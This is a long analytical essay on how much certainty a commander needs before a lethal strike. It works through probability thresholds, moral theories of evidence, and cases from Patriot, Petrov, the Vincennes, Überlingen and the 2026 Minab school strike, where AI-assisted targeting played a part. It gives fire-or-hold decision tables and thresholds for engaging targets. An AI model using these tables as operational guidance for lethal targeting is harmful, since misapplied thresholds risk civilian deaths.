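A defender of the threshold formula could avoid the result in the bomb case by making C larger. To raise the threshold there from 0.04 to 0.5, he would have to count each civilian killed by the strike as 50 deaths, so that four civilians balanced the 200. But the same weight would apply to ordinary vehicles. Letting one of those go leads to only 0.4 deaths on average, so the ratio would be 500 to 1 and the threshold 0.998. The officer would have to hold fire even after the closer look had raised his probability to 0.988. A weight that gives a decent answer in the bomb case would make ordinary strikes nearly impossible, which is a reason to think that the duty not to kill the wrong person is more than a large number in the formula.

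Adil Haque, a legal theorist, treats it as a separate requirement in *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) and *Law and Morality at War* (2017). He starts from the premise that killing an innocent person violates that person's rights and is much harder to justify than failing to save someone. If so, a soldier can't make up for weak evidence about his target by pointing to the military advantage. The soldier needs a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, and he should accept some risk to himself to reduce his doubt. Haque's account handles the bomb case well but is less helpful at 0.90, because "reasonable" is as vague in morality as it is in law.

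In *In Dubious Battle* (2018), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that a fixed standard of certainty, such as the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt, gives implausible results. He prefers a form of decision theory whose weights take account of people's rights. A rule that always required 95 per cent certainty would permit a strike at 96 per cent to stop a minor raid but forbid one at 94 per cent to stop a massacre.

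In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), Lazar also argues that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more likely it was, on the killer's evidence, that the victim was innocent. Then C can't be a constant. To see the effect, suppose that a wrongful strike costs 20 × (1 + 10(1 − p)), a rule invented for illustration. At a probability of 0.90 a wrongful strike is twice as bad as before. Setting the two expected losses equal, with q for 1 − p, gives

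20q + 200q² = 1 − q

and so q is about 0.036. The threshold rises from 0.952 to 0.964. The formula can therefore accommodate some moral objections if its user lets the cost depend on the evidence.

*Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, is about living things, such as animals, whose moral status is uncertain. Guerrero argues that someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a creature has significant moral status is blameworthy for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. The officer's ignorance is different, because he knows that the people in the vehicle matter but not whether they are fighters whom he may attack. If the principle extends to him, he bears the burden of justifying the killing. The principle doesn't settle the bomb case, since 200 lives are a weighty reason to attack.

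The people a strike would protect have as much right to life as the people in the vehicle, and if the officer's job is to defend them, he owes them more than a passer-by would. Sometimes their claim to protection also undermines the practice of giving double weight to civilians killed by the strike. Suppose the same villagers are at risk from both mistaken strikes and the fighters, and none of them knows which is more likely to kill him. Each would want the policy that gave him the lowest total chance of being killed, and would have no reason to give one kind of death double weight. The threshold would then fall to 0.909, so the officer could strike at 0.92, though still not at 0.90.

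That argument fails if the people endangered by strikes live in one place and the people protected live in another, or are the officer's own soldiers. The first group would then bear the risk for the second group's benefit and have no reason to agree to it.

### Whether a track record can justify killing this person

All of these accounts concern how certain the officer must be, but another objection is that certainty of the wrong kind may never be enough. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a woman whom a cab forces off the road at night. Six of the ten cabs in town belong to Red Cab, and she has no other evidence about whose cab it was. Her claim against Red Cab is 60 per cent likely to be true, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely than not. Yet most people think that Red Cab shouldn't have to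 pay.

Thomson argues that the company's share of the cabs has no causal connection with this accident. If a witness had seen a red cab, the cab's colour would have helped to cause the report.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), call the missing property sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. If another company's cab had caused the accident, Red Cab would still have owned six of the ten cabs, but a witness would probably have reported a different colour. They think sensitivity matters to the law because of incentives, not for its own sake. A company that has to pay according to its market share gains nothing from driving carefully.

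In a military version, suppose the officer knows that 97 of the 100 identical vans leaving a depot carry fighters and the other three carry families. He can see one van and knows nothing else about it. The probability that it carries fighters is 0.97, which is above his threshold, but he would have the same evidence if it carried a family. The point about incentives also applies, because if an army attacks men in a district on the grounds that most men there fight, a man can't protect himself by staying out of the fighting.

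All identification is partly statistical. A witness's report is worth something only because witnesses are usually right, and a soldier who recognises an enemy uniform relies on few civilians wearing one. But this doesn't answer the objection. A court uses statistics about witnesses to decide how much to trust a report that the event itself helped to cause, whereas the number of cabs a company owns isn't a report of the event.

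The officer's evidence contains both sorts. Among surprising outputs that report a military vehicle, with the two checks independent:

| Evidence | If the vehicle is military | If the vehicle is civilian |
|---|---|---|
| The system's record stands at 32 out of 40 | Always | Always |
| The roadside sensor responds | 60% | 15% |
| The closer look confirms the output | 90% | 10% |
| The sensor responds and the closer look confirms | 54% | 1.5% |

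The record is completely insensitive to whether this vehicle is civilian, because 32 out of 40 is a fact about other vehicles. The two checks together are highly sensitive, because if this vehicle were civilian, there would be only a 1.5 per cent chance that both would indicate it was not.

But sensitive evidence can't replace the record. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the vehicles the officer sees is military, and he applies the same two checks to each. When both checks indicate a military vehicle, the likelihood ratio is 54/1.5, or 36, but the probability that the vehicle is military is only about 3.5 per cent. Someone who demanded evidence about the individual and ignored the base rate would kill far more civilians than someone who relied on the base rate alone with the vans.

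The system's output could be either sort of evidence. If the system matched a radio signal coming from the vehicle, the output is evidence about this vehicle, much like a witness's report. If it reacted to a make and colour that fighters often drive, it has only placed the vehicle in a group, and an innocent owner of such a car could do nothing to avoid being included. The officer can't tell which happened if he sees only a label and a score, so he has a moral as well as a practical reason to want software that shows which signals led to a recommendation.

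Part of the discomfort about the vans may also come from wondering why the officer doesn't find out more. If he could look inside the van, he ought to on any of the views described here, and Article 57 would require it. The case is hard when he can learn nothing more and the vans are about to attack. People then die if he refuses to act on statistics, and it isn't obvious that a family killed because a closer look was misleading has less to complain of than a family killed on statistics alone. Over many strikes, each with a 0.97 probability of hitting a legitimate target, three in 100 hit civilians whichever kind of evidence the officer has.

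A court can also be stricter than the officer can. It decides who must pay or go to prison for something that has already happened, and it can usually wait, while he is trying to prevent an attack. But he is proposing to kill people without a hearing, so the comparison hardly makes his proposal easier to justify.

Someone who presses the statistical objection would probably accept evidence that comes from this vehicle or its occupants, that would very likely be absent if they were civilians, and that concerns what makes them targets. A clear view of weapons being loaded or an intercepted call from inside the vehicle about the coming attack would qualify. The roadside sensor's reading is weaker evidence because tools are metal too. The officer could still use the system's record to refuse a strike. If the system had been right in only 10 of its 40 surprising outputs, the officer could hold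 fire for that reason alone, since the people in the vehicle would have no complaint about being spared on the basis of statistics.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The officer decides whether to act on his system's recommendation, but governments are now debating weapons that need no such decision. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires reviews to ensure that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated report from June 2026, this falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. The memorandum was part of a drive to speed up military use of AI, which Weaver (2026) describes in *Trump orders military to accelerate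 use of artificial intelligence*. No updated version seems to have appeared by late November.

NDTV also reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it, soon after a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The new doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It includes a warning against relying too heavily on AI output and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. When AI initiates a strike, the weapon fires unless someone objects, so the officer monitoring it would have to notice an error and be confident enough to intervene in time. Witnesses told the US Congress in September that even requiring human approval may not secure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

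International rules on autonomous weapons are at an early stage. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument, A News reports, and the group is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch had joined Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

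The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most others want. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. A second report by A News says major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

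Existing law, including the rule of doubt and the duty to verify, applies to autonomous weapons. But a weapon that classifies targets and fires without approval needs a score above which it will fire. The law has never specified that score, so someone has to choose it.

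## Real decisions worked through, and rules fixed in advance

The US Army faced a version of this choice with its Patriot missile system, which has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where many other aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of the defence.

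Patriot's software applied rules that engineers had written, so it was automated but not AI in today's sense. The same is true of the systems in the next three cases: a Soviet satellite warning system, a warship's combat system and a collision-avoidance device for airliners. The method still applies, because using Bayes' rule requires only knowing how often a source is right and wrong.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

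US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

That figure suggests a system that often confuses aircraft with missiles, but it did so extremely rarely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30 days of fighting:

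| | Number | Engaged by Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy ballistic missiles | 9 | 9 |
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 2 |

Patriot engaged all nine enemy missiles and one in every 20,500 friendly flights, so two of its 11 engagements were wrong. The prior odds that a given object was a missile were 9 to 41,000. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 20,500 gives posterior odds of 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 per cent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and nothing else had changed, 900 of 902 engagements would have been correct, or 99.8 per cent. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

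The rate per sortie is only a rough measure. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings. The two losses also had different causes. According to Hawley's later account, the F/A-18 was lost after radar interference created a false missile track, Patriot fired at the track, and the interceptor's own seeker found the aircraft. Such errors depend on how many radars are transmitting near each other, so the number of sorties would be a poor guide to how often they will happen in another war.

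The record also differs by label. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal.

| Label | Engagements | Correct | Estimate for the next one, by the rule of succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 9 | 83% |
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 | 33% |

A single case is very little evidence, but there was also reason to expect few real anti-radiation missiles. Aircraft usually launch them, and Iraq's air force stayed on the ground throughout the war. Suppose Patriot mistakes one friendly flight in 41,000 for such a missile, which would mean about one mistake during the war. If a crew expected Iraq to fire ten of the missiles in that time, the odds that the label was correct would be 10 to 1. If the crew expected 0.1, the odds would be 1 to 10. The Tornado was lost in the first days of the war, when nobody could be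 sure that Iraqi pilots would stay away, so the crew's odds were probably somewhere in between.

All these counts come from after the war. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, and their training had not prepared them to doubt the system. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades didn't fully solve the problem, and training did not cover the test results. Crews instead learned a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

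They also had little independent evidence. A friendly aircraft should answer a coded radio challenge, but the Defense Science Board found that this equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. A missile never answers, so if friendly aircraft fail to answer 1 per cent of the time, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If they fail to answer 25 per cent of the time, it is only 4 times as likely. A crew that doesn't know the failure rate can't tell how strongly silence points to a missile. Data links to other radars were also weak, and the board wrote that a battery could be very much alone.

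The crews in the 11 engagements apparently had no judgement of their own for the system to contradict, so these were not cases of surprising output. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He had warned the Army about this in 1992, which gives him a reason to see the losses as predictable, but the Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control.

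After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to allow time for a second look. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. When the false track appeared, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode, the rule made preparing to fire and authorising fire a single step, so the system fired at once.

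An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. That prevented further wrongful shots, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission. Iraq happened to fire no more of them at targets Patriot was defending, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

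The Army now teaches crews that Patriot can be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors were still far too frequent in a later test of upgraded software.

### Petrov's alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He correctly reported that it was false.

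Petrov later gave several reasons. His training had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles were far too few. The satellite system was new, and he didn't trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed any missiles. Nobody can assign exact probabilities to these reasons, but even very wide ranges are informative:

| | Least favourable to the alarm | Most favourable to the alarm |
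|---|---|---|
| Odds of a real attack, given an alarm | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Likelihood ratio of only five missiles | 1/100 | 1/5 |
| Likelihood ratio of no radar confirmation | 1/10 | 1 |
| Probability of a real attack | 1 in a million | 17% |

The odds in the first row compare the expected frequency of attacks with that of false alarms. The low figure is based on one attack in a thousand years and one false alarm a year. The high figure is based on one of each in ten years, which is pessimistic about the risk of war and optimistic about the reliability of a system that had been in service for only about a year. The risk of war was higher than normal that month because relations were unusually bad after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. This row already accounts for the system's newness.

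The second row depends on how likely the United States was to begin with a very small strike, perhaps to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger one. The third depends on how much time had passed, because missiles take some minutes to rise high enough for distant radars to detect them. The lack of a radar detection was therefore no evidence against an attack at first, but became strong evidence later.

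The alarm was therefore probably false on any of these assumptions. Petrov was less confident, and later said his decision was a 50-50 guess at best. With a likelihood ratio of 1/5 for the five missiles and no weight on the radars, he would have reached even odds only by starting at 5 to 1 that the alarm was real. The system's display may have raised his starting odds, since it rated the alarm's reliability at the highest level. But nobody could have checked that rating against a real attack, because none had ever occurred.

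The consequences also favoured caution. Five missiles couldn't have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so the leadership could have waited for the radars and still been able to retaliate. Launching in response to a false alarm would have started a nuclear war. The action threshold for a launch was therefore close to 100 per cent, far above 17 per cent.

Petrov, though, was reporting to people who might launch, not deciding whether to launch himself. If he thought the probability of a real attack was anything like 17 per cent, let alone 50, he arguably should have said so and let his superiors take reversible precautions, such as alerting the radar crews. But frightened leaders might have ignored the uncertainty and reacted to the word "attack", and Petrov was in a better position to judge that risk than anyone is now.

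Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight that reflected off high clouds at an angle where the satellite's sensors registered it as missile launches. All five reports had this one cause. Petrov couldn't have known that, but he knew they all came from the same system, which was a good reason not to treat the last four as independent confirmation of the first.

### Two disasters in which the machine was right

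Five years after Petrov's decision, a warship's crew acted on a mistaken belief while their own system held the correct data, which is a reason for caution about trusting instinct over a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. It was climbing along a commercial route, and the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the climb. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain believed it was an F-14 fighter about to attack.

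The Navy's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to misread the Aegis data. The effect was the same as if they had rejected the data, but this wasn't an override in the usual sense, because nobody seems to have read the altitude correctly and then decided that Aegis was wrong.

Invented but plausible figures show how much the mistake mattered:

| | Attacking fighter | Airliner after take-off |
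|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 20% | 95% |
| Level | 20% | 3% |
| Descending | 60% | 2% |

The aircraft hadn't answered repeated radio warnings, and an operator had reported a military transponder code. Suppose this other evidence left the captain with even odds of an attack. Learning that the aircraft was climbing would have lowered the probability to 17 per cent. The report that it was descending raised it to 97 per cent.

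A wrongful shot would kill 290 people. If failing to stop a real attack would kill 20 sailors on average, and all deaths count equally, the captain should fire only if the probability of an attack is above 0.94. If failing to stop it would kill 400, about the whole crew, the threshold falls to 0.42. On either assumption, he should have held fire given the correct altitude trend and fired given the incorrect one. The recordings that settled the question became available only afterwards, but the ship's displays showed the altitude at the time. A second person could have read it aloud twice, a few seconds apart, to check whether it was rising or falling.

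Hawley lists the Vincennes among the widely discussed accidents relevant to Patriot. He found no mention of any of them in the documents the Army's human-factors specialists had written about Patriot.

In the next case, a crew received a correct instruction from a machine and did the opposite. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft had TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, the devices coordinate by radio so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other to descend.

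A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb. They continued to descend, and the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instruction, again told them to descend. The Boeing's TCAS had meanwhile instructed its crew to descend, and they did. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the TCAS instructions began.

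| | Boeing descends, as its TCAS instructs | Boeing stays level, as the controller expects |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, as its TCAS instructs | Safe | Safe |
| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructs | Collision | Safe |

The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. He did not know that it was about to descend, but the Tupolev's TCAS had in effect allowed for the descent through its link with the Boeing. This reverses the broken-leg case, in which the person has a relevant fact that the formula lacks.

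The Tupolev's crew could reasonably have been confused about whether to follow the controller or TCAS. German investigators found that the international rules, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when the pilot of a Japan Airlines jumbo jet followed a controller's instruction to descend while his TCAS instructed him to climb. He narrowly missed another airliner, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

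In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made it explicit that a pilot must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller's. The pilot may depart from it if following it would endanger the aircraft, and a warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground takes precedence. Once the pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

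Aviation set a rule in advance for whether crews should follow TCAS, because even excellent judgement by each crew would not solve the problem. Each crew needs to predict what the other will do, and a rule makes that possible even if they can't speak to each other. Suppose each crew decides for itself and follows TCAS in 90 per cent of encounters. If their decisions are independent, both crews follow it in only 81 per cent of encounters. If a rule raises each crew's figure to 99 per cent, both follow it in about 98 per cent.

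### When a standing rule beats calculation on the spot

Coordination is a special advantage, but a standing rule can be better even when only one person has to decide. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer who is free to override it would catch a share s of its errors, but would also wrongly override a share f of its correct outputs. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, allowing overrides reduces the total number of errors only if

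e × s > (1 − e) × f

| System wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors prevented per 10,000 cases | Errors added per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 |
| 18% | 50% | 5% | 900 | 410 |

In the first row, the reviewer catches errors very well, but his overrides do more harm than good because the system is so rarely wrong. To break even, he could wrongly override at most about 0.8 per cent of its correct outputs. In the second row, which uses Patriot's 18 per cent, a reviewer who is much worse at catching errors improves the result.

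If one mistake does more harm than the other, each side of the formula has to be multiplied by the harm its mistake does. Suppose the system in the second row recommends shooting at incoming missiles, and failing to shoot at a real one is ten times as bad as a wrongful shot. The overrides then prevent 900 units of harm and add 4,100, so the crew should follow a rule to fire. If a wrongful shot is ten times as bad instead, the overrides prevent 9,000 units and add 410. A crew under heavy missile attack should therefore have a different rule for the same system than a crew with many friendly aircraft overhead.

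The reviewer's own estimates of s and f are not very reliable. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues presumably thought their overrides helped. An organisation has to measure both rates from many similar cases, which is possible for collision warnings and nearly impossible for nuclear attacks. Petrov could not have followed a reliable rule of this kind, because nobody had the records to write one.

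Rules have a further weakness in war, because an enemy who learns a rule will exploit it, whereas two pilots on a collision course both want to avoid the collision. If Patriot crews never fired at anything in a safe return corridor, a path that the Defense Science Board wanted to reserve for friendly aircraft, an enemy pilot would try to fly along it. Commanders can change the corridors, but crews who haven't heard about the change will then shoot at friendly aircraft. People also need to rehearse a rule before they rely on it. With the launcher rule of 2003, a single realistic exercise might have revealed that "ready" meant "fire".

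Calculating in advance often gives the same answer as calculating on the spot, and saves time. The officer with the targeting-support system has a threshold of 0.952 and two possible checks, the roadside sensor and the closer look by drone. For a surprising "military" output without a detector flag, the possible results are:

| Roadside sensor | Closer look | Probability that the vehicle is military | Decision |
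|---|---|---|---|
| Responds | Confirms | 0.99 | Strike |
| Responds | Doesn't confirm | 0.50 | Hold fire |
| Doesn't respond | Confirms | 0.90 | Hold fire |
| Doesn't respond | Doesn't confirm | 0.10 | Hold fire |

His unit can replace the arithmetic with a single rule never to strike on such an output unless both checks support it. The rule should expire whenever the supplier changes the model, the rate of surprises jumps or new audits change the record. Until then, it also protects the officer from pressure to find a reason to make an exception for this vehicle.

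A crew with less time needs something shorter still. They can take the rows of the following table in order, act on the first that applies, and start again at the top after any check:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| A standing rule covers this output, and none of its listed exceptions applies | Follow the rule |
| Someone has confirmed a fact that the system lacks and that rules out the target | Hold fire and report the fact |
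| The system recommends holding fire on a target that is not attacking anyone | Hold fire |
| An independent check can finish before the target escapes or attacks | Make the check |
| Conditions are outside those tested, or the system has a poor record or none with this label | Hold fire unless independent evidence is enough by itself |
| The probability is above the threshold, and there is good evidence about this particular target | Fire |
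| Anything else | Hold fire |

The table applies once commanders have set the threshold and the standing rules, including any rule to fire at incoming missiles. In the Tornado case, with no such rule for anti-radiation missiles, a crew following the fifth row would have held fire, provided that they knew the test results. If the missile had been real, they might have died. But they could also have switched off their radar, which can make an anti-radiation missile miss, and switched it back on a minute later if the contact proved friendly. A good standing rule would give them that option, since they wouldn't have time to think of it.

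### Minab, and targets that surprise nobody

Two American strikes did involve AI in today's sense, and the earlier one closely resembles the officer's case. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, image-recognition software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

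The software correctly identified a vehicle, but that was no evidence that the men in it were fighters. Because their status is disputed, an auditor should record the case as "unknown".

In the later strike, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

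Weapons analysts identified fragments from the strike site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. President Trump, however, said in July that he didn't think the United States was responsible, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The Pentagon began an investigation in March. In October, its officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

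The reports largely agree that the main US targeting database still listed the school as a military site because its land had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* describes satellite images showing separate walls and entrances by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures a year later. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst used a tool not linked to the targeting database, and the pictures planners relied on were seven years old.

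AI's role is much less clear. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help rank targets. Hitting more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left little time to examine each one. People familiar with the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Investigators reportedly concluded that staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports.

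There is also no public evidence that AI selected the school. The Decoder says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day as part of Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Even if The Decoder's account is correct, it doesn't show that Claude suggested the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who say that the compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over many years. He argues that closer AI analysis of the images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike.

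Albergotti's article appeared in March, months before Bloomberg's account of the investigation, but the two are compatible. People may have made the original error, and reliance on AI may have made them less likely to find it. The speed that Maven allowed would matter even if its outputs all accurately reflected the data it received.

The machines may have been right in one respect. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that some records were years out of date and needed checking. According to CNN's sources, commanders in a hurry set these alerts aside. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) notes that US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. Software can flag an old record without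 AI. If such alerts appear on a large share of targets, they are weak evidence about any one target but a good reason to re-check them all.

The alerts mattered especially for buildings. CNN's sources said that analysts updated mobile and more dangerous targets first and left fixed sites until later. That order made some sense, because information about a mobile target goes out of date sooner. But a building stays in place during a check, so there was less reason to skip one. Commanders could argue for striking a real base quickly, before the enemy had time to empty it, but that argument had no bearing on whether this building was a base.

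Apart from the alerts, apparently nothing about the target looked wrong. It passed reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) to the defence secretary says that the school was on "the lists of verified targets". If all the reviewers relied on the same database record, their approvals added no independent evidence, just as the analyst's second reading from the roadside sensor added none. Central Command's civilian-harm team might have checked other evidence, but it had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site.

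This shows a limit of any method that begins with a surprise. The reviewers had no judgement of their own for the output to contradict, so they had no reason to ask whether it was insight or error. Albergotti's sources describe a procedure with the same gap. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have sent the images to be compared by computer vision, but they were unlikely to notice one without older and newer pictures side by side.

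Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets on a list are buildings that have become civilian, and the system and the reviewers both rely on the old records. They will agree about all 20, so a review triggered only by surprise will find none of them. A random check of 100 targets would find two on average, with an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding even one would show that the list was unsafe to use, but the check would still leave about 18 of the buildings on it.

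Finding the rest requires checking every target, even those nobody doubts. For fixed sites, the rule could require an analyst who hasn't seen the target record to identify the building from a recent picture before anyone approves a strike. An analyst who saw a football field and painted walls would probably have said "school", which would have made the database's classification a surprising output. At ten minutes per picture, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts.

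Software can make some of these checks too. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many errors they miss. If they search only the records that led to a mistake, they may not catch it, but a new image could reveal it.
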